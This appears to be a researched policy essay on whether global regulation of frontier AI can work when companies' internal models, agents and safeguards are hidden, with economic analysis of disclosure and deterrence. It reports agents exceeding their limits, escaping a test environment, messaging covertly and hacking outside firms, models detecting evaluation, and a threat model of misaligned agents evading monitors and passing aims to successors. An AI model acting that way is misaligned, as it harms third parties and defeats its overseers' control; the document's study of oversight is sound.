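# Can global regulation of frontier AI work when outsiders cannot see what leading companies are building?

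## What is hidden, from whom, and what would count as effective regulation?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Few companies train them, because training is expensive. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of a single training run for a frontier model at close to $1 billion. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek and Alibaba train large general-purpose models in China, so a rule with worldwide effect has to bind companies in two rival states.

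In the autumn of 2026 several of these companies asked governments to regulate them. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and that the government gain authority to block a model's training or release. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there had been no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal of this kind. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules with fixed costs that startups, unlike large companies, cannot absorb.

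Any such law would face an information asymmetry, because the developer knows things relevant to the rules that the regulator does not. Much of this information concerns the period before a model goes on sale.

### From training to release

Developers first pre-train a model by running a very large body of data through thousands of chips. In post-training, they sharpen particular skills and shape the model's behaviour. Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See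 the AI*, points out that this threshold is a proxy and does not test what a model can do.

Each of the models behind the well-known chatbots spends months inside the company before release, according to AI Frontiers, while staff test and refine it. Developers also use models for their own work before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, which is called internal deployment. This can start before a model is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff used the company's Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development.

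The version of a model that a company uses internally may differ considerably from the one it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and models with permission to read a company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. A customer's chatbot has no such permissions. They also argue that internal deployment shapes everything the public later sees, because a model that helps with AI research influences which models come next and how soon. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that the world's most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

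Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper include only systems available exclusively within the developing organisation. Charnock and colleagues object that a model on public sale may do the same sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining the training infrastructure, and they define internal deployment by the task. If a law used Kwon and Casper's narrower definition, a developer could exempt a model from the rules for internal deployment by selling access to it, even while its own staff kept using it with wider permissions than any customer has.

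### Who can see what

An outsider is anyone without the developer's own access. Outsiders include the public, independent evaluators, the developer's home government, foreign governments and international bodies, and these groups do not see the same things.

Different outsiders also need different information. They may want to know a model's capabilities, including whether it could help someone build a weapon. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* warns that a model able to generate bioweapons could reach the market without the public or politicians knowing. Outsiders may also ask how a company uses the model internally, including which jobs it does, how long it works unattended, and how many of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They may ask about safeguards, such as monitors, access limits and training meant to prevent harm, and about incidents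 in which those safeguards failed. Compute shows the scale of a project. Research plans and algorithms show its direction, and competitors would want these most.

The case for secrecy is stronger for some of these than for others. A count of incidents may embarrass a company, but it gives a rival little to copy, whereas a training algorithm is a trade secret. Details of a monitoring system fall in between. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that attackers could use them to evade the monitor, as could a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They propose publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive detail to auditors and regulators in confidence.

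Anthropic and OpenAI have already let government testers in the United States and Britain attack unpublished versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch forbidden requests, and the testers found ways through. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes a voluntary commitment by developers to share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

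For a large American developer, the position in late 2026 was roughly as follows.

| Information | The public | Independent evaluators and home government | Other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, mostly at release | Tests before release, largely voluntary | Mostly the published scores |
| Internal uses | General statements | Company papers and answers for some evaluators; risk summaries under some state laws | Reports to the EU, fuller for models on the market |
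| Safeguards | Outlines of methods | Trial attacks, by invitation | Trial attacks by Britain; outlines for most |
| Incidents | Whatever companies or the press reveal | Reports under some state laws | Reports of serious incidents to the EU |
| Compute | Outside estimates | Estimates and voluntary figures; a US federal reporting duty ended in 2025 | Estimates from chip sales, satellite images and power use |
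| Research plans and algorithms | Published papers | Little, except for evaluators who work inside the company | Published papers, and whatever spies obtain |

Governments also keep secrets. In September 2026 the White House had a framework for reviewing frontier models but had not made it public. The big companies had read it in a preview that largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House could have kept less of it secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that American export controls have for decades set published thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the methods of assessment stayed classified.

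### Three tests of an effective rule

A rule on frontier AI can be effective only if it can target the right activity, someone can detect a breach, and someone can respond to it. These are tests of whether a rule can bind. A rule might pass all three and still impose burdens that outweigh its benefits, which is closer to Sacks's complaint.

Whether a law covers hidden systems depends partly on how it is drafted. Kwon and Casper examined a US federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found that its enforcement applied only once a developer released a system externally. A company could run even a dangerous system in-house for years without consequence. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound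 by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may already cover some models that never reach the public. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach is attractive when companies are secretive, because a regulator can usually tell that a very large AI company exists even when it cannot list the company's models.

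A poorly set target is harder to correct. Developers publish capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger precautions. Anthropic first set its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at the point where a model could "significantly help" some kinds of groups make and use such weapons. According to Bello, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that a new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but thought the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. Anthropic may have been right about the model, but if a law had adopted each company's own threshold, the rewrite would have changed the legal threshold too.

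Detection depends on where the evidence comes from. Disclosure is information that the developer writes and hands over. In an audit, an independent party examines whether the developer's claims or practices hold up. Verification checks whether a party follows an agreed rule, using evidence that does not rest on that party's word. Disclosure alone is the weakest of the three because the developer decides what to report. Anthropic's model reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", Amodei wrote in a passage that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

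Once a product is on the market, users' complaints and the work of journalists, researchers and competitors provide evidence about it, whether or not its maker cooperates. Internal deployment produces no such evidence. The federal bill would have let regulators demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have had to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because regulators need information for oversight that they could compel only through oversight. They contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

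Even two governments with equal access to a model could disagree in good faith about whether a breach had occurred. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Models can also show evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in real use.

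An arrangement that passes the detection test as domestic law can still fail it as a treaty, because the other parties to a treaty also need to know about breaches. If the US government learns in confidence that an American company has broken an international limit, China and the EU will not know unless the US government tells them and they believe it.

The response to a breach might be a fine, a ban on sales, an order to stop training, the loss of chip supplies, or a treaty partner's decision to drop its own limits. Each requires some leverage over the developer. A foreign government can ban a product from its market, but this costs the company little if it never meant to sell the product there, though it may have other products to lose. Penalties must also come quickly, because a penalty imposed after an in-house model has helped build its successor does not reverse that contribution.

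Brinton's proposal in *If it's not safe for the public* meets some of these tests better than others. It would allow developers to use only publicly released models for their internal research. The aim is precise, and regulators could respond to a violation with a fine or a stop order. But violations would be hard to detect, because outsiders can't see whether an office is using a public model or an unreleased one.

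### What "global" can mean, and who believes what

No binding worldwide regime for frontier models exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and excludes national defence. "Global regulation" therefore has to mean a national or regional law that applies abroad, like the EU's AI Act; a joint commitment, such as the limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company offers as a starting point for shared safety standards; or a treaty that nobody has written yet. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish-Norwegian call for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

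Some writers think outsiders must be able to see what companies are building before regulation can work. Bello argues that states cannot act together on a threshold unless they have defined it and know when a model has crossed it. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* makes the general case, and an essay in Noema proposes a Global AI Observatory as a prerequisite for more serious regulation.

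Others think disclosure is enough if independent parties check it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes embedded evaluators, outside staff with employee-like access, as the key step for making commitments verifiable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes requiring them by law, along with risk assessments and audits.

A third approach is to regulate AI through chips, which are physical objects that a state can count without reading a company's files. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, backed by a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips.

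Another option is confidential access, in which a company's home government sees its strongest models but the public need not. A 2025 article in AI Frontiers proposes that the US government require companies to give it more information about their in-house systems while protecting those systems from rival companies, hackers and foreign adversaries.

Sceptics reply that no global regime will work, with or without transparency at home. They argue that if the United States slowed down, it could not confirm that China had done the same, because China would refuse monitoring that exposed its secrets and could defeat monitoring tools designed to protect those secrets.

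AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) sets out that sceptical case and rejects it. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading companies, with read-only access to logs, code and messages, while records of chip production help to expose hidden projects. The plan needs no new technology, but it would give the fullest view of the companies to the outsiders whom developers and their home governments least want to admit. The sceptics' technical objection is much weaker against human inspectors, but their doubt about consent remains, and the article leaves that to political will.

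## How far ahead of public knowledge is the work inside the companies?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They presented solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

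Outsiders learned a good deal about the model's mathematical ability from the release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*.

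Anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. But outsiders cannot learn from the proof how much compute was used to train the model, whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or what OpenAI uses it for internally. They also cannot rerun the problems the model failed to solve.

### A year of results from unreleased models

OpenAI had done this before on a smaller scale. In February it ran an internal model on ten unpublished research problems, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model had probably solved at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. At the start of August the company announced ten more results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer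 science* estimated that the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model.

In September OpenAI announced a machine-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company ran around 10,000 coordinated agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) for 88 hours. Releasing a model does not fully close the gap between what its developer and the public can do with it, because customers with access to the same model can rarely afford to run 10,000 copies for days.

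Anthropic's results were in cryptography, where an unpublished discovery could do more harm. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods that includes HAWK, with results from an internal Claude model. One described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

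Cryptographers can check these results, as mathematicians can check OpenAI's, but they cannot tell whether the same models have found other weaknesses that the company has not published. Outsiders did know more about the model behind the July results, because Anthropic had already published a long report on it.

### From first internal use to release

That report lets outsiders date much of Mythos Preview's move from internal to external use. Because signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind, before staff could use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 24 February as the day an early version became available to staff.

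The public first learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by accident. In late March, security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished files in an unsecured store linked to the company's website, including a draft post describing the model, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Outside groups, including government bodies, had tested the model before the announcement, but the system card doesn't give the dates.

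According to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on a newer version of Mythos in May. On 29 July, Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) still described Mythos as unreleased.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after first wide internal use |
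|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Not established | Not established |
| Staff can use an early version | 24 February | 0 |
| Outsiders find the draft post | Late March; exact day not established | About 30 |
| Outside groups first test the model | Not established; before the system card | 42 at most |
| Anthropic publishes the system card and announces partner access | 7 April | 42 |
| UK institute reports on a newer version | 13 May | 78 |
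| Model still not on general release | 29 July | 155 |
| General release of Mythos Preview | Not established | More than 155, if it happened at all |

The most important figure for a regulator is the 42 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when the company's staff were using the model but its latest published risk report did not cover it. The most capable model in that report was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable. The longer wait for general release matters less here, because outsiders by then knew the model existed. Anthropic held it back mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

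OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the week of 8 September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), about five weeks after announcing the first results from its internal version. The date staff began using Astra is not established. OpenAI also trained several research models in May and June that it never meant to release, so they have no release lag.

A six-week lead matters more when AI progresses faster. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that pace, Anthropic's staff were about a third of a doubling ahead of the public when the company announced the model. By the end of July, users without special access were more than a full doubling behind, unless another company's model had caught up.

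### Why the internal version may matter more

In January 2025, most companies' safety policies centred on testing a model before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but not powerful models, which can endanger people who have never used them. Before the test takes place, thieves could steal a model's weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended aims while still in training.

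METR therefore recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use and secure a model's weights before developing a more powerful one. It did not ask them to publish everything, and it conceded that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection. Anthropic's 24-hour review, thirteen months later, was a narrow step toward METR's recommendations. Anthropic carried out the review itself and examined whether the model might damage the company's own infrastructure.

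*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined how internal use of AI models differs from public use. An internal model has fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and it may be available only to a few people or to other AI systems. A company can also use it for AI research, which helps the company stay ahead.

Apollo saw two main dangers in this. A model that covertly pursued its own aims could gain resources and influence while doing research, even safety research. A company whose models sped up its own progress could gather enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Apollo also expected competition to push companies towards releasing less, but events in 2026 support this prediction only weakly. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of announcing its results, and Anthropic gave cybersecurity as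 its main reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

There is stronger evidence that models now do much of the research. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that agents completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the output. In November OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure work rather than progress. People still set the general direction and make the most important decisions, including whether to release a model.

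Human oversight has not grown with the work. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity on its most-used internal platform, and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That is at most one in a million of all records. Software, including other AI models, does the other checks.

Pistillo and colleagues describe how this could go wrong over several generations of models. An agent with unintended aims helps prepare training data for its successor or run the successor's safety tests. The successor inherits those aims, the tests fail to reveal them, and the developer trusts the new model with more of the work. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but an outsider would have trouble ruling it out because only the company holds the training records and test logs that would contain the evidence.

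The same delay in disclosure hides more progress when research speeds up. In September 2026 Alan Chan, Yoshua Bengio and twenty co-authors, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The paper, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, defines such an explosion as AI-driven progress "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". If two years of progress took three months, a six-week delay would hide about a year's worth of advances at the old pace. A reporting deadline that is reasonable today could then be too long to be useful.

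Progress had sped up by late 2026 but had not reached that speed. In April Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not compressed two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. By November METR estimated that AI was probably helping Anthropic to improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate.

### When agents reached outside systems

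In July 2026, without being told to, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment, with weaker safeguards than it applies to products. A research model for internal use only, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an unusually full chronology. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests. By 11 July agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, and on 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on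 19 July. The company linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and had told Hugging Face and the public by the next day.

Executives at other AI companies then pressed for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after its first public statement.

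OpenAI's leaders told the victim and the public quickly once they understood what had happened. But about eight weeks passed between the first observation by staff and the public statement, and for most of that time the leaders did not know what their agents were doing. If a regulator had asked them in June whether the tests were isolated, they might have given a wrong answer in good faith. A law that relies on executives to report what they know would not have prevented this delay.

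Incidents involving internal agents affected all the leading AI companies in 2026, not just OpenAI, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In July, Anthropic published an account of three cases from its cybersecurity tests, and a wider investigation followed in October. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta said that its AI had hacked another company. Other reports described OpenAI agents meddling with US government websites and using a German wiki to pass messages, and *Fortune* wrote that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks. Some of this news came from the companies and some from the press, with no common deadline for disclosure.

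OpenAI's detection improved. In one case it disclosed in September, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. This is far better than eight weeks, but agents can do a lot in two and a half hours.

After the July incident, OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. After a research model again gained limited access to the internet, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

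### The case that the gap is small

Outsiders arguably know most of what matters already, because companies publish long reports, their employees talk freely, and rivals soon catch up with any lead.

The reports are detailed. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes reckless actions by early versions of the model and problems that the company found in its own safety processes after staff had begun using it. In April, a careful reader could learn far more about this model than about most products on sale. But such reports usually appear when a model goes on sale, and Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic had published one without a general release. The reports also do not explain how a company divides its research between people and agents. The public learned of the model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion because of the damage it did.

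Company staff do speak publicly about AI. In May 2026, Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* that AI research would become automated from end to end and that society might not be ready. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon discussed the July incident in public, as Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recounts. The same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open statement about pacing the technology. These statements show outsiders what well-informed people expect and fear, but outsiders cannot use them to check how many agents a company runs or what permissions those agents have.

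The argument from rivals is the strongest of the three. If several companies reach the same ability within months of each other, none of them can keep it secret for long, and outsiders can study the version that comes to market first. OpenAI expected many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the July incident soon. In the UK institute's tests in May, the newer version of Mythos outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though perhaps not by much. It completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. But the comparison covers only models that the institute could test. If every leading company keeps a stronger model in-house, their public models can perform similarly while all being weaker than the in-house ones.

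Sceptics of a large gap are mostly right about capabilities for now. The known delays run from weeks to a few months, which a regulator could work with if progress did not speed up much further. Their case is much weaker on how companies use their models internally. Even a quick release does not reveal that use, and neither does a rival's product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that even basic metrics for the automation of AI research still need development, and suggests building secure systems through which outside authorities could follow the internal use of the most capable models.

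## Why do companies keep information back, and how does that weaken rules?

AI developers keep much of their work hidden because they would lose something by disclosing it and usually lose little by saying nothing. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, mainly in markets for used cars, insurance and shares. Their work helps show what a regulator must inspect directly and when partial information is enough.

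### Hidden traits and hidden actions

Hidden traits cause a problem economists call adverse selection. In George Akerlof's classic example, buyers of used cars cannot tell good ones from "lemons", so they pay only an average price. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) notes that owners of good cars keep them if that price is too low. The cars left on sale are then worse than average.

Suppose a regulator offered quick approval to any model whose developer declared that it could not help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer of a harmless model would save a few weeks, but the developer of a dangerous one would gain far more, because a full examination might keep its model off the market. The offer would therefore appeal most to the developers whose models the regulator most needed to examine.

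In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people use AI products when they can't easily tell which ones are bad. Over ten rounds, participants could hand tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems. Without any information about the systems, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them accuracy scores, without a second measure of quality, helped enough to offset a doubling of bad systems. Participants who saw both measures still gave only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Incomplete labels can evidently help a lot, at least when the labels are true and the people using them are consumers choosing a product.

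Hidden actions cause a different problem, moral hazard. An employer who sees only the results of someone's work has trouble rewarding effort. A regulator would have similar trouble enforcing a rule that required developers to supervise the AI agents they use internally. Supervision costs money and slows research, so a company has a reason to do less of it, and outsiders would see no difference until something went wrong.

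Even a clean record is weak evidence that a company is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year and a careless one has a 3% chance. If a regulator initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either, a year without incidents should raise its estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to only 50.5%. In Milgrom's analysis, paying by results makes sense when better results are evidence of greater effort. Here the evidence is so weak that the regulator would learn far more by examining the supervision directly.

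### Why silence should give a company away

In theory, outsiders can learn a great deal from what a company leaves out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a company's best policy is to disclose everything, even if no law requires it. Economists call this result "unravelling".

In a simple example, five developers have safety practices that deserve scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average score of 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 publish theirs. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Outsiders can then infer roughly how bad the last developer's practices are, even if it stays silent.

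In Milgrom's "games of persuasion", a salesman or a regulated firm may conceal facts but may not lie about them. The buyer or regulator assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the firm does best by revealing everything.

If a regulator could treat every gap in a frontier AI company's report as an admission, it would hardly need inspectors. This would work only if outsiders could check the company's claims and notice the gaps, disclosure were free, and everyone knew that the company had the missing information.

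According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the 1981 result rests on the assumption that antifraud laws keep sellers truthful. But a developer can mislead without lying by reporting only the tests on which its model did well. Erlei and colleagues warn that companies can curate their model cards, the documents that describe a model's properties, in this way. Outsiders cannot notice a missing test if they don't know which tests the company ran, or a missing model if they don't know it exists. Developers also know some things through skill and experience, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says this knowledge may be hard to pass on even when the law requires sharing.

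Corporate filings suggest that companies can withhold bad news without much trouble. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 reports about AI that companies had filed with the US financial regulator. Around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. The sample includes many companies that are not frontier developers, and some may have had no bad news to report. Still, if investors took silence as a sign of bad news, many more companies would probably disclose moderately bad news to keep investors from assuming worse.

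Investors can even find silence reassuring. *No news is good news* models companies that risk lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Investors expect such news to come out, so they reward a company that reports none. But a company may also be silent because it is hiding something. Incident reporting in AI has the same weakness. Even when a law requires developers to report serious incidents, a regulator that receives no report cannot tell from the silence whether a developer had no incident or concealed one.

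### When a warning helps a rival

A public warning about a dangerous AI may also prompt a rival to speed up its own research. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this mathematically with a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous. A warning lets others prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software, but it also suggests to the rival that the laboratory has made progress, since dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects.

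If a warning prompts a rival to chase the laboratory's lead, the laboratory with the most valuable lead loses most, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced one. In the 1981 models, those with the best news speak first, but here the laboratory whose warning might matter most has the strongest reason to withhold it. The rival allows for this and does not always respond to a warning. If it did, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that a warning would no longer signal a lead worth chasing.

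A government might try to get more warnings by paying laboratories for them. In Ding's model, up to a certain level, doubling a laboratory's total benefit from reporting doubles the number of warnings. It also doubles the chance that each warning provokes the rival, so episodes of racing quadruple. The average progress of the laboratories that issue warnings stays the same. A regulator who read only the published warnings would see more of them, all accurate, but could miss the increase in racing.

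Ding still finds that voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk, even after counting the rival's response, if a laboratory's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. A subsidy can change this result because it may pay a laboratory to issue a warning that adds more risk by provoking the race than it removes by helping to prevent the accident.

Some evidence suggests that rivals react to news of progress. Ding notes that OpenAI began targeting the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its dangers, OpenAI expanded its programme of restricted access to cybersecurity tools, though the programme had existed since February. Outsiders can't tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release plans. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation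 "fear-based marketing", which is consistent with a rival taking a safety warning as a boast.

Charnock and colleagues also accept that more transparency about AI research could intensify a race, but they consider the risk minimal if regulators and other third parties gain better oversight in return. Their position is closer to Ding's than it looks, because Ding is mainly concerned with warnings that competitors can read, and much of what Charnock and colleagues want disclosed could go to regulators in confidence.

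### When the company does not know either

Unravelling fails when a company might be silent because it has no result to disclose. Outsiders then can't tell a company that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test. Companies can really be ignorant, as in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's leaders did not understand what their own agents were doing.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that requiring developers to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some from testing rigorously. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing, and its maker must publish any test it runs. The maker can expect $50 million on average whether or not it tests, so it has no financial reason to pay for a test. If the maker can withhold a bad result, testing becomes attractive, because a good result raises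 the price and buyers who see no result may assume the maker never ran a test.

A rule that only requires companies to publish what they find rewards them for not looking. The regulator also has to require tests, and needs some way to tell whether companies ran them properly.

### When a breach does not pay

None of this means that a regulator must see everything. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. If *p* is the probability of detection, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, a breach does not pay when

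*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a required safety test and deploying its model sooner. If the fine is $1 million, the company comes out $99 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught, so better inspections would not deter it. If the fine is instead 3% of a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, breaking the rule is unprofitable on average once the probability of detection exceeds 100 ÷ 1,500, or about 7%. These figures are invented, but actual laws contain fines on both scales.

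Regulators can therefore deter breaches even if they see only part of what companies do, provided the penalty is large. A regulator that thoroughly examined one training run in twelve, chosen at random, would have a detection rate of about 8%. Long-running breaches are easier to deter because the chance of exposure grows over time. If there were a 2% chance each month that an employee, a leaked document or an accident would expose an illegal internal deployment, the chance of exposure within a year would be above 20%.

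Even if every breach were detected, a fine of $1.5 billion would not deter a company that stood to gain $2 billion from breaking the rules. A few months' lead over rivals might be worth that much, particularly if the hidden model helps to build its successor. A higher fine would help only up to what the company can pay, and only if the company believed its government would impose it on a national champion.

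A large penalty also makes concealment more valuable. If the chance of detection is 10%, the $1.5 billion fine in the earlier example gives a breach an expected cost of $150 million, which makes it unprofitable. If the company can halve that chance by spending $20 million on hiding the evidence, its expected cost falls to $95 million, including the cost of hiding, and the breach is profitable again. Regulators who rely on heavy fines therefore have to protect the evidence too, for example by making the destruction of records a separate offence.

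The calculation also fails when a company breaks a rule without knowing it, because its leaders cannot weigh the consequences of a breach they have not noticed. A fine for inadequate monitoring might persuade them to look harder.

The condition fails most seriously when harm is irreversible, because it compares the penalty with the company's gain and leaves out the damage to everyone else. A fine that prevents nineteen breaches in twenty works well for late paperwork, but it would be a poor defence against the release of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the twentieth breach might do more damage than any court could repair. To prevent such harms, someone outside the company has to check before the company acts, which requires much fuller access than occasional inspections.

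### How companies manage harmful information

Companies can keep regulators uninformed in more ways than by concealing files. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice that obstruct the understanding of risk. A company can influence which research is done and how, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust them, or avoid recognising the risk.

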